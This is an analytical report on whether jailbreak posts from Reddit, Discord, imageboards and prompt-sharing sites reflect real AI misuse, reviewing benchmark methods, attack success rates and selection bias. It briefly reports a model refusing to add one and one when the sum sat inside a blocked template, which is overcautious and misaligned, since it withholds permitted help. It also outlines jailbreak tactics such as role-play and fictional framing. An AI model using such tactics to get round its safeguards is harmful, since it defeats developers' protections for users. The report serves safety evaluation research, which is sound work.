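# Online communities as evidence of how people try to misuse AI

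## What a misuse attempt is and where test prompts come from

A misuse attempt is a request for an AI system to help with something harmful or forbidden, whether or not the system complies. An example is asking a chatbot to write an email that poses as the recipient's bank. The companies that build AI systems train them to refuse such requests, and many add filters that check what users type and what the system answers. To test these safeguards, the companies and outside researchers send the systems requests that should be refused and count how many get through.

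Specialists write some test requests, and language models generate many more. Another source is posts from fringe communities, where people trade ways around AI safeguards, show off the results and ask each other for help. A fringe community here means an online group outside the mainstream whose members share or request forbidden uses of AI. It may be a jailbreak group on Reddit or Discord, an imageboard (a forum such as 4chan, where mostly anonymous users post pictures and text), or a forum where people buy and sell cybercrime tools. It is plausible but not certain that these posts show what people who misuse AI really ask for, since members don't write them as tests.

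"Harmful or forbidden" covers more than crime. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by the security association ASIS International, counts intentionally using an AI system to cause harm or for criminal purposes as misuse. Providers, meaning the companies that run AI services and can see their logs, also forbid things that are neither criminal nor plainly harmful, so whether a request counts can depend on whose rules apply. Even professional test writers misjudge the boundary. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) inspected 160 "harmful" prompts that another team had written, ten for each of sixteen forbidden categories. Of the ten prompts under political activities, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two clearly did not break it. The adult-content prompts included a question about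 how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model should not be marked as failing for answering.

### Goal and tactic

Suppose an online bookshop runs a chatbot and has trained it never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A customer asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot refuses. She then says she is writing a play in which a librarian describes the novel's last chapter, and asks the chatbot to write the librarian's speech. Her goal is still to learn the murderer's name, and the play is her tactic for getting it.

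Her second message is a jailbreak, an input meant to make a model give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. (The word is older than chatbots; *RICoTA* (2025) traces it to a technical term for getting round the restrictions on private systems.) If she then posts the play scene on a forum, with a blank in place of the novel's title, she has published a prompt template, which is reusable jailbreak text to which users add their own requests. Readers can learn her tactic from the post, but not which novel the next user will ask about or whether there will be a next user.

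Chouldechova and colleagues put the same distinction in symbols. They write *P* for the bare request and treat a jailbreak as a transformation τ that turns *P* into a new prompt, τ(*P*). A direct request is the special case where the transformation changes nothing, so τ(*P*) = *P*. The customer's first question was therefore a misuse attempt too, though it involved no jailbreak. A collection of only jailbreaks leaves out direct requests like this one.

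The distribution of misuse attempts is the share of all attempts in a given period that involves each goal, tactic, type of user and system. A collection of prompts can accurately represent one of these and be useless for studying another. This matters because researchers often take tactics from one source and goals from another.

### How testers get their prompts

In expert red teaming, recruited specialists act as attackers to show what a skilled and determined person could do. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) took 28 jailbreaks from three sources: submissions to Anthropic's bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses), the work of red-teamers at the British and American government AI safety institutes, and published academic attacks. Most of the 28 came from experienced people attacking safeguards that were already in use.

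Synthetic prompts, which a model generates or a program assembles, take little effort to produce and can cover every category on a list. For *XGUARD*, Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025) built 3,840 prompts about extremist content by combining six variables, including four formats of online post, three subjects, five kinds of speaker and four methods of manipulation. They describe the prompts as "sourced from real-world data such as social media and news", but a program assembled the combinations. A full grid with three subjects gives each subject a third of the prompts, regardless of what extremists actually ask for. Abishethvarman and colleagues acknowledge that semi-templated prompts may miss the variety of what real users type.

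Many tests fall between these two methods, including HarmBench, a widely used benchmark (a fixed, published set of test prompts with a scoring rule). According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), its makers had GPT-4 condense the acceptable-use policies of major AI companies into guidelines, wrote forbidden behaviours by hand, and removed those with a plausible innocent use. Removing those behaviours makes scoring simpler, because nobody has to argue about whether a refusal was right. But people with bad intentions have good reason to make their requests look innocent, and a test set made this way contains few such requests.

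Community mining means taking or adapting what members of an online community posted. It is meant to capture what people want and how they try to get it when no researcher has set them a task, which researchers using the other methods have to imagine. The British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists red-teaming results, tests on existing datasets and automated robustness tests among the evidence that developers can gather. Community-mined prompts would count as an existing dataset, but a dataset's label does not always show what kinds of prompts it contains. For example, the dataset behind *WildGuard* (2024), a moderation tool, mixes generated prompts, prompts from real users and prompts written by paid or volunteer annotators.

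### Three things called "prompts from the wild"

Researchers say that a prompt comes "from the wild" when nobody wrote it for a test. In the bookshop, the phrase would cover the question that the customer typed to the chatbot, which is a record of an attempt. It would also cover two kinds of text that are not records of attempts, namely the play scene that she posted for others and a furious review of the novel that a researcher later pastes into the chatbot to see what happens.

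*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched two large public collections of conversation logs, which record what users typed and what the system answered. The users had not been instructed to break anything. The researchers took conversations that an automatic moderation tool had flagged and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. A person submitted each of these prompts to a model, so they are a very direct record of attempts, although the second filter removed requests that the test model handled safely.

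GPT-4 then separated the core request in each prompt from the tactics around it, and other language models applied new combinations of those tactics to harmful requests from other sources. The researchers describe the resulting training set of 262,000 prompts and answers, some of them deliberately harmless, as synthetic. Language models wrote the finished prompts using tactics that real users had tried.

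For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, nearly all on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. To measure whether these templates worked, they needed questions to insert into them, so they had GPT-4 generate 30 for each of 13 scenarios drawn from OpenAI's usage policy, 390 in all, and checked by hand that the questions were relevant. This is a sensible way to test safeguards, but the questions aren't evidence of what jailbreakers want, because they came from a company's policy and a language model rather than from the communities. The templates themselves occasionally hint at what people want (some require profanity in every sentence), but a posted template doesn't show how often people used it, if they used it at all.

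Some test prompts are ordinary hostile posts. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sampled a million comments from 4chan's politics board and a million from Reddit and fed them to two chatbots, reasoning that any comment in a thread can serve as a query to another. About 8% of the chatbots' answers to the 4chan comments were toxic, and some of the comments that drew toxic answers were not toxic themselves. These results are evidence of how chatbots behave, but not of misuse attempts, because the people who wrote the comments were arguing with each other and weren't asking a machine for anything.

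### One example or a rate

For some purposes, it doesn't matter where a prompt comes from. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", in which a single example is enough to reveal an unknown weakness. A jailbreak that gets past a safeguard does so whoever wrote it. Repeated attempts also make such examples easy to find. The same researchers calculate that if a prompt succeeds once in a hundred tries, someone who tries it 392 times has about a 98% chance of at least one success. Such examples don't show how many people attempt misuse. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, with red teaming to identify failures and field testing to determine how far they extend in regular use.

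Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer, and this rate depends on the mix of prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that it can estimate something only if the tester has specified a "goal distribution", the population of requests that the test prompts represent. Suppose a model complies with 60% of requests for help with fraud and 5% of requests for help with weapons. A test with equal numbers of each yields a success rate of 32.5%. If nine in ten real attempts concern fraud and the rest concern weapons, the same model with the same safeguards has a success rate of 54.5% among real attempts.

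The prompts may not be the weakest part of these tests. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, scored every set of prompts from five benchmarks with every benchmark's scoring method, across 13 open-source models. Changing the scoring method moved the measured rate of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), though they call the comparison suggestive because the sample was small. Even a perfect sample of real attempts would still need a sound judge of the answers. But all five benchmarks take their categories from providers' usage policies, which list what a company forbids but not how often people ask for it. The prompt sets are therefore similar, and the experiment could not show how much the results would change if the prompts followed real attempts.

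### What a safety case needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer that has experts compile a set of harmful requests covering the stages of one route to large-scale harm. According to the paper, the share of requests at each stage should match what a malicious actor would produce. A red team then tries to get those requests answered despite the safeguards, and the developer records how long this takes.

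Their calculation depends on this requirement. Let *Q* be the number of useful requests that a novice makes per day and *E*(*r*) the number of days it takes to get round the safeguards for *r* requests. Progress that would have taken *r*/*Q* days without safeguards now takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, and the developer works out the remaining risk from that delay. For example, a novice who needs 50 answers and gets five a day would take ten days without safeguards. If the red team's results suggest that evasion takes 20 days, the developer will expect the novice to need 30. But if the test set held too many requests of a sort that the safeguards block well, and evasion takes only five days for the requests the novice needs, the novice will finish in 15 days, half the time the developer expected.

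The outline of the safety case lists only "Expert assessment" as support for the claim that the request set is representative, but gives five separate pieces of evidence that the red team is competent and well motivated. An appendix recommends consulting experts and using studies of how much AI helps people with such tasks. The red team may search online communities, including social media and black markets, for new jailbreaks, as real users would, but the scheme does not use these communities to estimate how common each goal is.

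That may be reasonable, because Clymer and colleagues define "misuse attempt" much more narrowly than this report does, as a novice with less than $30,000 spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Few members of a jailbreak group are likely to fit that description, so a developer could learn almost nothing about such novices even from a collection that represents the group accurately. Still, experts are judging what other people ask for, and some of those people post their requests and methods where researchers can read them. The question is whether collections from fringe communities show the real distribution of misuse attempts better than expert red teaming, synthetic prompts and providers' own logs do, and if so, for which goals, tactics and users.

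## How a community sample can misstate the whole

A misuse attempt enters a researcher's collection only if somebody posts it and the researcher finds the post. Some kinds of attempt are more likely than others to get that far, and this selection bias can distort the shares of fraud, sexual content and other misuse in the collection. If every kind had the same chance, even a collection that held one attempt in ten thousand would show roughly the right shares.

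Let *p*(*x*) be the true share of attempts that are of type *x*, and let *s*(*x*) be the chance that someone posts an attempt of that type and the researcher collects it. The share of type *x* in the collection is then

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*s*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*y*)*s*(*y*)

where the sum runs over all types *y* and makes the shares add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, use the same relation to connect a biased sample to the population behind it.

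Here is an invented example with 100,000 attempts of four types. The last column gives the model's attack success rate for each type.

| Type of attempt | True share | Chance of entering the sample | Posts in the sample | Share of the sample | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 70% | 1% | 700 | 94.0% | 2% |
| Fraud | 25% | 0.1% | 25 | 3.4% | 10% |
| Hacking | 4% | 0.5% | 20 | 2.7% | 5% |
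| Weapons | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

In a made-up example, fraud accounts for a quarter of all attempts to misuse AI but only about a thirtieth of the community sample. Hacking is one-sixth as common as fraud, yet appears in the sample almost as often. A real sample could be skewed this way because someone who makes sexual stories with a chatbot may enjoy showing them off, while a fraudster has good reason to keep quiet.

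The distortion carries over to test results. Weighted by the true shares, the attack success rate is 4.1%. Weighted by the sample's shares, it is 2.3%, because the model is weakest against fraud and the sample contains hardly any. A developer who trusted the sample would expect the model to answer about 2,300 of the 100,000 requests, when it really answers about 4,100. (If the model were weakest against sexual content instead, the sample would make it look worse than it is.)

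Collecting more posts in the same way doesn't correct a biased estimate. With 745 posts, the 95% margin of error around the 2.3% is about 1.1 percentage points. With 74,500, the margin shrinks to about 0.1 points, but the estimate is still 2.3%. Statisticians call this the big data paradox. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) summarizes it as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In the 2024 US presidential election poll it analyzed, states with bigger samples had bigger errors in Trump's predicted vote share. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found a similar pattern when it compared two vaccination surveys in India with official records for May to September 2021. The larger survey, which was not a random sample, had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%. The smaller one, which had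 a proper sampling design, had a median of 2,700 respondents and an average error of 14%.

### Undoing the selection

A researcher who knows *s*(*x*) can correct the sample simply by counting each post 1/*s*(*x*) times. In the example, each post about sexual content counts as 100 attempts, each fraud post as 1,000 and each hacking post as 200. The 700, 25 and 20 posts then represent 70,000, 25,000 and 4,000 attempts, and the estimated overall attack success rate is 4.14%, close to the true 4.11%. Survey statisticians weight samples of volunteers in the same way, as in *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025).

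The researcher needs only the relative chances, for example that people are ten times as likely to post an attempt at sexual content as an attempt at fraud. As Cortes and colleagues note, multiplying every chance by the same factor doesn't change the correction.

Weapons are a different matter. There are no weapons posts to reweight, and 1/*s*(*x*) is undefined when *s*(*x*) is zero. Cortes and colleagues have to assume that every type has some chance of selection. Chen, Li and Wu (2023), in *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples*, look at what happens when this assumption fails. Even if the estimate for the part of the population that the sample can reach is perfect, it misses the average for the whole by

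*W*₁(*μ*₀ − *μ*₁)

where *W*₁ is the share of the population that can never enter the sample, *μ*₀ is the average among those who can and *μ*₁ is the average among those who can't. In the example this is 1% × (4.14% − 1%), or about 0.03 percentage points, which is exactly the gap that reweighting left.

The missing weapons requests barely affect the average, but that doesn't make them safe to ignore. The model answers ten of the 1,000 weapons requests, and those ten answers might do more harm than the other 4,100 combined. A developer can't learn about them from this sample, however it is weighted.

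Chen and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which a sample can miss people. If it is more or less a matter of luck who can enter the sample, the ordinary corrections still work. Their example is a survey at local shopping centres, where any given consumer has a real chance of turning up during the survey period, even if some don't. The corrections fail when a whole group is shut out because of a trait its members share, as people without internet access are in an online survey, because the sample then includes no one from that group. A hobbyist who happens not to have joined a jailbreak group is like the absent shopper. A careful criminal who never discusses methods with strangers is more like the person without internet access, and nobody can tell from the posts how many such criminals there are.

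For most types, though, *s*(*x*) is unknown. Wu (2022) argues in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* that this is the real difficulty with volunteer samples. Designed surveys also select some people more often than others, but the designers know the chances of selection and can correct for them. Correcting a volunteer sample requires outside information about the population, usually from a second, properly random survey that records the same background characteristics. For misuse attempts, the nearest equivalent would be a random sample of a provider's logs, sorted by type. But a researcher who had that could read that provider's true shares directly from the logs and wouldn't need the forum posts to estimate them.

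Without outside information, the researcher has to guess, and the results depend heavily on the guesses. If the researcher puts the chance for fraud at 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the 25 fraud posts stand for 12,500 attempts, fraud's estimated share falls from 25% to about 14%, and the overall attack success rate falls to 3.3%. Even with the right weights, the estimate is unreliable because it rests on so few posts. Random variation could easily have produced 30 fraud posts instead of 25, which would have raised the estimate by 5,000 attempts. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) warns that the errors from this kind of weighting can become excessively large when selection bias is strong.

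Reweighting by type can still mislead, because it assumes that the fraud attempts people post are like the ones they don't. Suppose fraudsters are nine times as likely to post a request that worked as one that the model refused, and the sample still contains 25 fraud posts. One real fraud attempt in ten succeeds, so about half of the posted ones will be successes. A tester relying on the posts would then put the success rate for fraud at 50%, and reweighting would bring the overall figure to 14.2%, more than three times the true rate. Without reweighting, the figure would be 3.7%, which is closer only because two errors happen to cancel. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) uses the standard term "non-ignorable" for selection that depends on the missing values themselves. Correcting for it requires knowing how posting depends on success as well as on type.

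### Why some attempts are likelier to be posted

People probably post successful jailbreaks more often than failed ones, since a prompt that the model refused is of little use to others. Websites can strengthen this preference. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), the sharing site JailbreakChat briefly vetted uploaded prompts and let logged-in users vote on whether they worked. The site then listed prompts by net votes, so visitors saw the most successful ones first. Shen and colleagues suggest that users also spread effective prompts across sites, while the rest soon disappear. A researcher who starts collecting late will therefore mostly find prompts that worked.

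Boasting causes a different problem. The selection formula assumes that every post records a real attempt, even if people post some attempts more often than others. Someone who invents or exaggerates a success adds an attempt that never took place in that form, and no weight on *s*(*x*) can remove it. It is unclear how common this is. Shen and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the reliability of the prompts in their collection, because most appear to come from amateurs. They also observe that comments on these posts often discuss whether the prompt works. Those comments could help a researcher filter out false claims, though a prompt that fails for one user may well have worked for another.

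Moderators also remove some posts and authors delete others, so a researcher who collects data months later gets only what is left. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) examines the resulting bias. Studying it required data that ordinary collection methods can't supply, because they don't return removed posts. If moderators remove the most harmful requests first, as seems likely, *s*(*x*) will be lowest for the attempts that safety researchers most want to see.

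Other attempts never become public. To find Discord groups, Shen and colleagues searched a public directory for the keyword "ChatGPT", inspected the 20 largest results and ended up with six groups that had channels for collecting prompts. This search could not find groups outside the directory and had almost no chance of finding small ones. Even in the groups they found, some members explicitly asked others not to share prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. A researcher who watched only Reddit would have missed it during that time, and would never have seen prompts that stayed in the Discord groups.

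The choice of sites matters for less secretive material too, since 42.9% of the jailbreaks in *PrompTrend* (2025) appeared on Discord first. Search terms narrow the sample further. Shen and colleagues chose their Reddit forums by looking for posts that contained "ChatGPT", and in the general forums they relied on users' tags, such as "Jailbreak". They were therefore less likely to include people who attacked another company's chatbot or didn't tag their posts. To check their labels, they asked three people to classify 200 ordinary prompts and 200 jailbreaks, and the three agreed almost perfectly. This tests whether the collected prompts were sorted correctly, but it can't show what the search missed. *A method to evaluate the reliability of social media data* (2020) explains that platforms can also limit the sample, because the programming interface that researchers usually use to request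 posts can restrict how many they get, from what period and how precisely they can search.

Searching for English keywords can also skew a sample, because it mostly finds English posts. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, suggests what such a search might miss. Its annotators developed scenarios that fit African contexts, including mob justice and scams involving mobile money and pensions. Of the 343 resulting prompts, 33.5% concerned physical harm and 25.4% fraud or deception. These shares reflect what the annotators thought of, not how often people make such requests. Still, if people do ask chatbots for help with mobile-money scams, many will ask in other languages, and an English-language jailbreak forum is a poor place to look for their requests.

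Finally, a few prolific posters can skew a sample. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' data, 632 did so only once, while 28 shared about nine each over more than 100 days. Those 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, contributed roughly 250 of the 1,405 prompts, or about 18%. The most active account shared 36 prompts, so any preference its owner had for particular goals or tactics would carry 36 times the weight of a one-time poster's.

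### People, attempts and prompts

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the researcher is trying to count. Suppose 20 people want sexual content and each sends 50 requests in a week, all drawn from the same ten prompts. Another 30 people want help with fraud, and each sends five requests, with no prompt repeated among them. Sexual content then accounts for 40% of the people (20 of 50), 87% of the attempts (1,000 of 1,150) and 6% of the distinct prompts (10 of 160). All three figures are correct, but any one of them alone could easily mislead a reader.

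The distribution of misuse attempts counts each attempt, so 87% is the relevant figure here. Community collections mostly contain posts rather than attempts, and a template may appear in one post while thousands of people use it, or in thirty posts while hardly anyone does. Surveys usually count people instead. For example, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) asked participants whether they had ever tried to jailbreak a chatbot.

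Copies also make the number of distinct prompts uncertain. Shen and colleagues compared all 1,405 jailbreak prompts by how many characters would have to change to turn one into another, and linked any two whose similarity was above 0.5. This produced 131 groups, though a different threshold would have produced a different number. Counting all 1,405 prompts separately treats every small rewording as new, while counting only the groups treats thorough rewrites as copies.

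Removing copies makes sense for a developer who wants to know which tactics exist, because one example of each is enough. But it may discard useful information about how common a tactic is, since people probably copy a prompt partly because they use it. Keeping all the copies doesn't give the frequency of attempts either, because reposts also reflect how easy a site makes it to share.

### Estimating the tactics that no site shows

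Researchers can use the overlap between sites to estimate coverage, the part of the real range of attempts that a collection contains. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist catches, marks and releases some fish, then later counts the marked fish in a second catch. Epidemiologists apply the same idea to overlapping lists of people. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* explains that surveys seriously undercount rare and stigmatised groups such as people who inject drugs, so researchers use indirect methods like this one. People who misuse AI may be hard to survey for similar reasons.

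Suppose a researcher finds 400 tactics on one site and 300 on another, with 120 appearing on both. Of the second site's 300 tactics, 40% are also on the first. If the second site is a fair sample of all tactics, then the first site contains about 40% of them, and the total is 400 / 0.4 = 1,000. In general, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers on the two lists and *m* is the overlap. The researcher has seen 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 different tactics, so about 420 remain unseen.

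Now suppose that members of the second site copy tactics from the first, which raises the overlap to 200 while the two lists stay the same length. The estimate becomes 400 × 300 / 200 = 600. The researcher has now seen 500 different tactics and concludes that only 100 are missing. The first site seems to hold two thirds of all tactics rather than 40%. The real number of tactics is the same as before, and the collection looks more complete only because people copied each other.

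*On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that the method underestimates the total when an item on one list is more likely to be on the other, and that this often happens in public health data. In *Recapture or Precapture*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) study a case that closely resembles copying, in which one service refers people directly to another, as when a court sends a drug user for treatment. They call these people "precaptured". It is as if the biologist had kept some fish from the first catch in a bucket and tipped them into the second. Jailbreak prompts also move from one source to another. Shen and colleagues found that groups of similar prompts tended to start on Reddit or Discord and appeared on prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average.

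More lists allow more elaborate models, but those models can still give very different estimates. Jones and colleagues took three official lists of problem drug users in England, containing 192,551 people in all, and fitted models with different assumptions about how the lists were related. Four of the models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The standard procedure would have selected the highest, which experts considered infeasible because it implied that 2.7% of adults aged 15 to 64 used heroin or crack cocaine. The experts could reject it because they had other evidence, such as the number of drug-related deaths, but nobody has a comparable check on the number of jailbreak tactics.

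Reporting a range is more honest. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) show in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* that the data don't determine a single total without further assumptions, but that even rough knowledge of how the lists depend on each other can narrow the range of possible totals. In the example with an overlap of 200, suppose the researcher is confident that being on the first site multiplies a tactic's odds of being on the second by between one (no copying) and five. Before allowing for chance, the total then lies between 600 and 1,000, which is a wide range but includes the right answer.

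The total can be wrong even without copying. *Estimating the Undetected Burden of Respiratory Syncytial Virus Hospitalizations in Adults*, which applies the method to hospital patients, gives two conditions besides independence: the population must stay stable during the study, and the researchers must be able to match cases across the lists. Tactics are harder to match than patients because a researcher must judge when two differently worded prompts use the same trick. A researcher who missed 40 of the original 120 matches would estimate 1,500 tactics instead of 1,000. The population of tactics is also unstable, because users keep inventing new ones as providers block the old.

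Some tactics are also much easier to find than others, and *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that ignoring such differences can bias the estimated total in complicated ways. A tactic that its inventor never shares cannot appear on any list. The estimated 420 unseen tactics include only those that could have appeared on these sites but didn't, so private tactics would add to that number.

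## Prompts collected from sharing sites and imageboards

Shen and colleagues' collection, JailbreakHub, holds 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites, and two open datasets. Of these, 1,405 (9.3%) are jailbreaks, and the rest are ordinary prompts, such as instructions that turn ChatGPT into a translator. The collection covers ChatGPT's first year, so few of its jailbreaks are likely to work today, but it still shows what people posted and how the choice of sources shapes a collection.

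The 9.3% doesn't show how common misuse is, because it depends on which sources the researchers included. Five sources contributed only jailbreaks, including r/ChatGPT, a general forum where the researchers went through 163,549 posts and kept 176 prompts. Two websites for prompts of every kind, FlowGPT and AIPRM, supplied 84% of the whole collection, and jailbreaks made up only 4.6% and 0.6% of their contributions, respectively. Adding another general prompt site would have lowered the 9.3% without any change in people's behavior.

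### Who posted jailbreaks, and where

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September 2023, websites supplied at least 75%. Shen and colleagues attribute this shift to users who had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and offer the two as a service on a website, while the older communities helped to advertise it.

That may be right, but the researchers watched a fixed list of places. The latest prompts from two of their six Discord servers date from September 2023, the month of the switch, and the latest from a third date from April. If the members had moved to other servers, the data would look much the same. Either way, a researcher who watched only the same Reddit forums and Discord servers would have missed about three quarters of the jailbreaks the team found in late 2023.

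FlowGPT also asks people who upload a prompt to name the model it is for. Uploaders named GPT-3.5 for 90% of the jailbreaks and GPT-4 for under 3%. This is the best evidence in the collection on which systems people attacked, because the team found its Reddit and Discord sources by searching for "ChatGPT", which would favor prompts written for ChatGPT. But the free version of ChatGPT used GPT-3.5, so the 90% figure may reflect how many people used that model rather than a particular interest in attacking it.

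The busiest of the 28 long-running accounts belonged to someone who refined jailbreaks across three Discord servers for 250 days and adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Researchers would need to interview people to learn why they put in so much work, since the prompts don't show it.

The 131 groups of similar texts described earlier are easy to mistake for groups of people. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, a paper from October 2026, says that Shen and colleagues identified "131 jailbreak communities over platforms such as Reddit and Discord". The researchers also tried three other grouping methods, which gave 127, 130 and 140 groups. About nine in ten of the 131 groups contain fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts spread the prompts in one of these small groups across two sources over 42 days. The 11 larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and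 208 days.

The larger groups mostly rely on a few tactics, such as giving the model a character to play, setting the request in a fictional world, or claiming that the usual rules don't apply. Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or parts of words), one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. Many users probably copy these templates, since few people are likely to write that much from scratch for each request.

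### Real templates, invented questions

Shen and colleagues describe a test set of 107,250 samples built from 390 questions that GPT-4 generated, 30 for each of 13 forbidden categories. They took five templates from each of the 11 largest groups, put every question into all 55 templates, and sent each combination five times (390 × 55 × 5 = 107,250).

The choice of goals affects the main result. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions when the researchers asked them directly and 68.5% when they used a template, but these averages combine categories with very different rates.

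| Category | Answered without a template | Answered with a template |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% |
| Pornography | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| All 13 categories, weighted equally | 41.0% | 68.5% |

If jailbreakers mainly want help with fraud, the templates raise their success rate by more than 60 percentage points, compared with only seven if they mainly want pornography. The average also depends on which categories count as misuse. The list includes political lobbying and legal, financial and health advice, which OpenAI's policy restricted but which many people would not call harmful. For those four categories together, templates made the model slightly less likely to answer. Without them, the average gain rises from 28 points to 41.

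When the researchers tested lobbying by using a template from FlowGPT to ask for campaign emails, they got a refusal stating that the model's "sole purpose is satisfying men's desires". Whoever wrote that template presumably wanted sexual role-play rather than a general-purpose jailbreak. Using it to ask about lobbying or malware therefore tests a combination that perhaps no user ever tried.

The researchers also tested 129 templates drawn at random from the smaller groups, which succeeded 64.4% of the time. The popular ones did only slightly better on average, though a larger share of them succeeded more than 95% of the time (15 of 55, against 16 of 129). Popularity seems to be a weak guide to how well a template works, and a collection limited to the most popular ones would miss some that work just as well.

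### How long templates lasted

Five templates succeeded more than 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. But a template can stay online long after it stops working. JailbreakChat, one of the three websites, added no prompts after May 2023, but according to *JailbreaksOverTime*, its owner maintained the site until 2024, so visitors could still find the old prompts. Three of the 11 largest groups may have lasted much longer than their recorded lifespans, because they gained their latest prompt in December 2023, when the collection ended.

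To find out how long the templates kept working, Shen and colleagues ran the same test on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023.

| Version | Direct questions | Templates from the 11 largest groups | Templates from smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

By November, the templates had almost stopped working, while direct questions worked as well as before. The November version even refused to add one and one when the sum was inside a blocked template. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had introduced an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. The templates, rather than the requests inside them, seem to have triggered the refusals.

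The less popular templates remained slightly more effective, perhaps because OpenAI had concentrated on the prompts that were easiest to find. None from the large groups succeeded more than 48% of the time in November, but three from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time. A developer who tests a new model on old public templates, such as those the researchers released, may therefore get a reassuring result mainly because providers have had time to block them. A person who asks directly, or who has a template that never became popular, may succeed much more often than the test suggests.

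### PrompTrend's 198 items

*PrompTrend* describes a system for continuously monitoring online communities. From January to May 2025, its software searched Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and the code-sharing site GitHub. It selected posts that contained enough of 127 security-related terms, and a language model then filtered them for relevance. This produced 352 candidates, of which the software could read 312. Removing near-duplicates left 198.

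The search was better suited to finding people who discuss jailbreaks as a security problem than people who simply use them. Someone who wants a chatbot to write an explicit story may not use any of the 127 search terms. On Reddit, the search covered r/ChatGPT and two forums for enthusiasts, but not r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had supplied more of JailbreakHub's jailbreaks than any other Reddit forum.

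| Source | Jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues | Items in *PrompTrend* | Success rate in *PrompTrend* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 469 (33.4%) | 85 (42.9%) | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 425 (30.2%) | 62 (31.3%) | 2.1% |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 509 (36.2%) | not searched | |
| GitHub | not searched | 36 (18.2%) | 1.3% |
| Security forums | not searched | 15 (7.6%) | 1.7% |
| Open datasets | 2 (0.1%) | not searched | |

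Discord comes first in the newer collection partly because the software didn't search prompt-sharing websites, the largest source in the older one. Among items from Discord and Reddit alone, Discord's share is similar in both collections, at 58% in the newer and 52% in the older. *PrompTrend* also presents Discord as the place where jailbreaks start before they spread, but the study took a single snapshot and did not follow any post from one site to another. The 42.9% is only the share of items that the software found on Discord, and those items may not have started there.

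The success rates need even more care, because they don't measure how well the original posts worked. The researchers rewrote every item in 71 ways, for example by translating it, encoding it or adding an emotional appeal, and sent the results to nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2.8% for Discord is an average over all those versions. A post that worked well as written could still score close to zero if most of its rewrites failed. For the same reason, comparing these rates with the 68.5% from 2023 doesn't show that models have become thirty times safer.

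The rewrites also undermine the paper's claim that psychological manipulation by communities is now the dominant threat. The emotional appeal was the most successful kind of rewrite, working in 4.9% of tests, but the researchers applied it to all 198 items, including the technical ones from GitHub. Its success rate therefore measures how models respond to emotional appeals, not how often people make them.

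Discord's lead over GitHub is also less certain than it looks. Against Anthropic's models, Discord items succeeded 3.9% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7% to 4.1%. That is the interval one gets by treating all 30,175 tests (85 items × 71 rewrites × 5 models) as independent. They aren't, because each item accounts for 355 of the tests, and another Discord post might have produced quite different results. GitHub supplied only 36 items. If the researchers had swapped one that never worked for one that worked in 54% of its tests, GitHub's overall rate would have risen from 1.3% to 2.8%, the same as Discord's. The paper describes the differences between platforms as small in practical terms.

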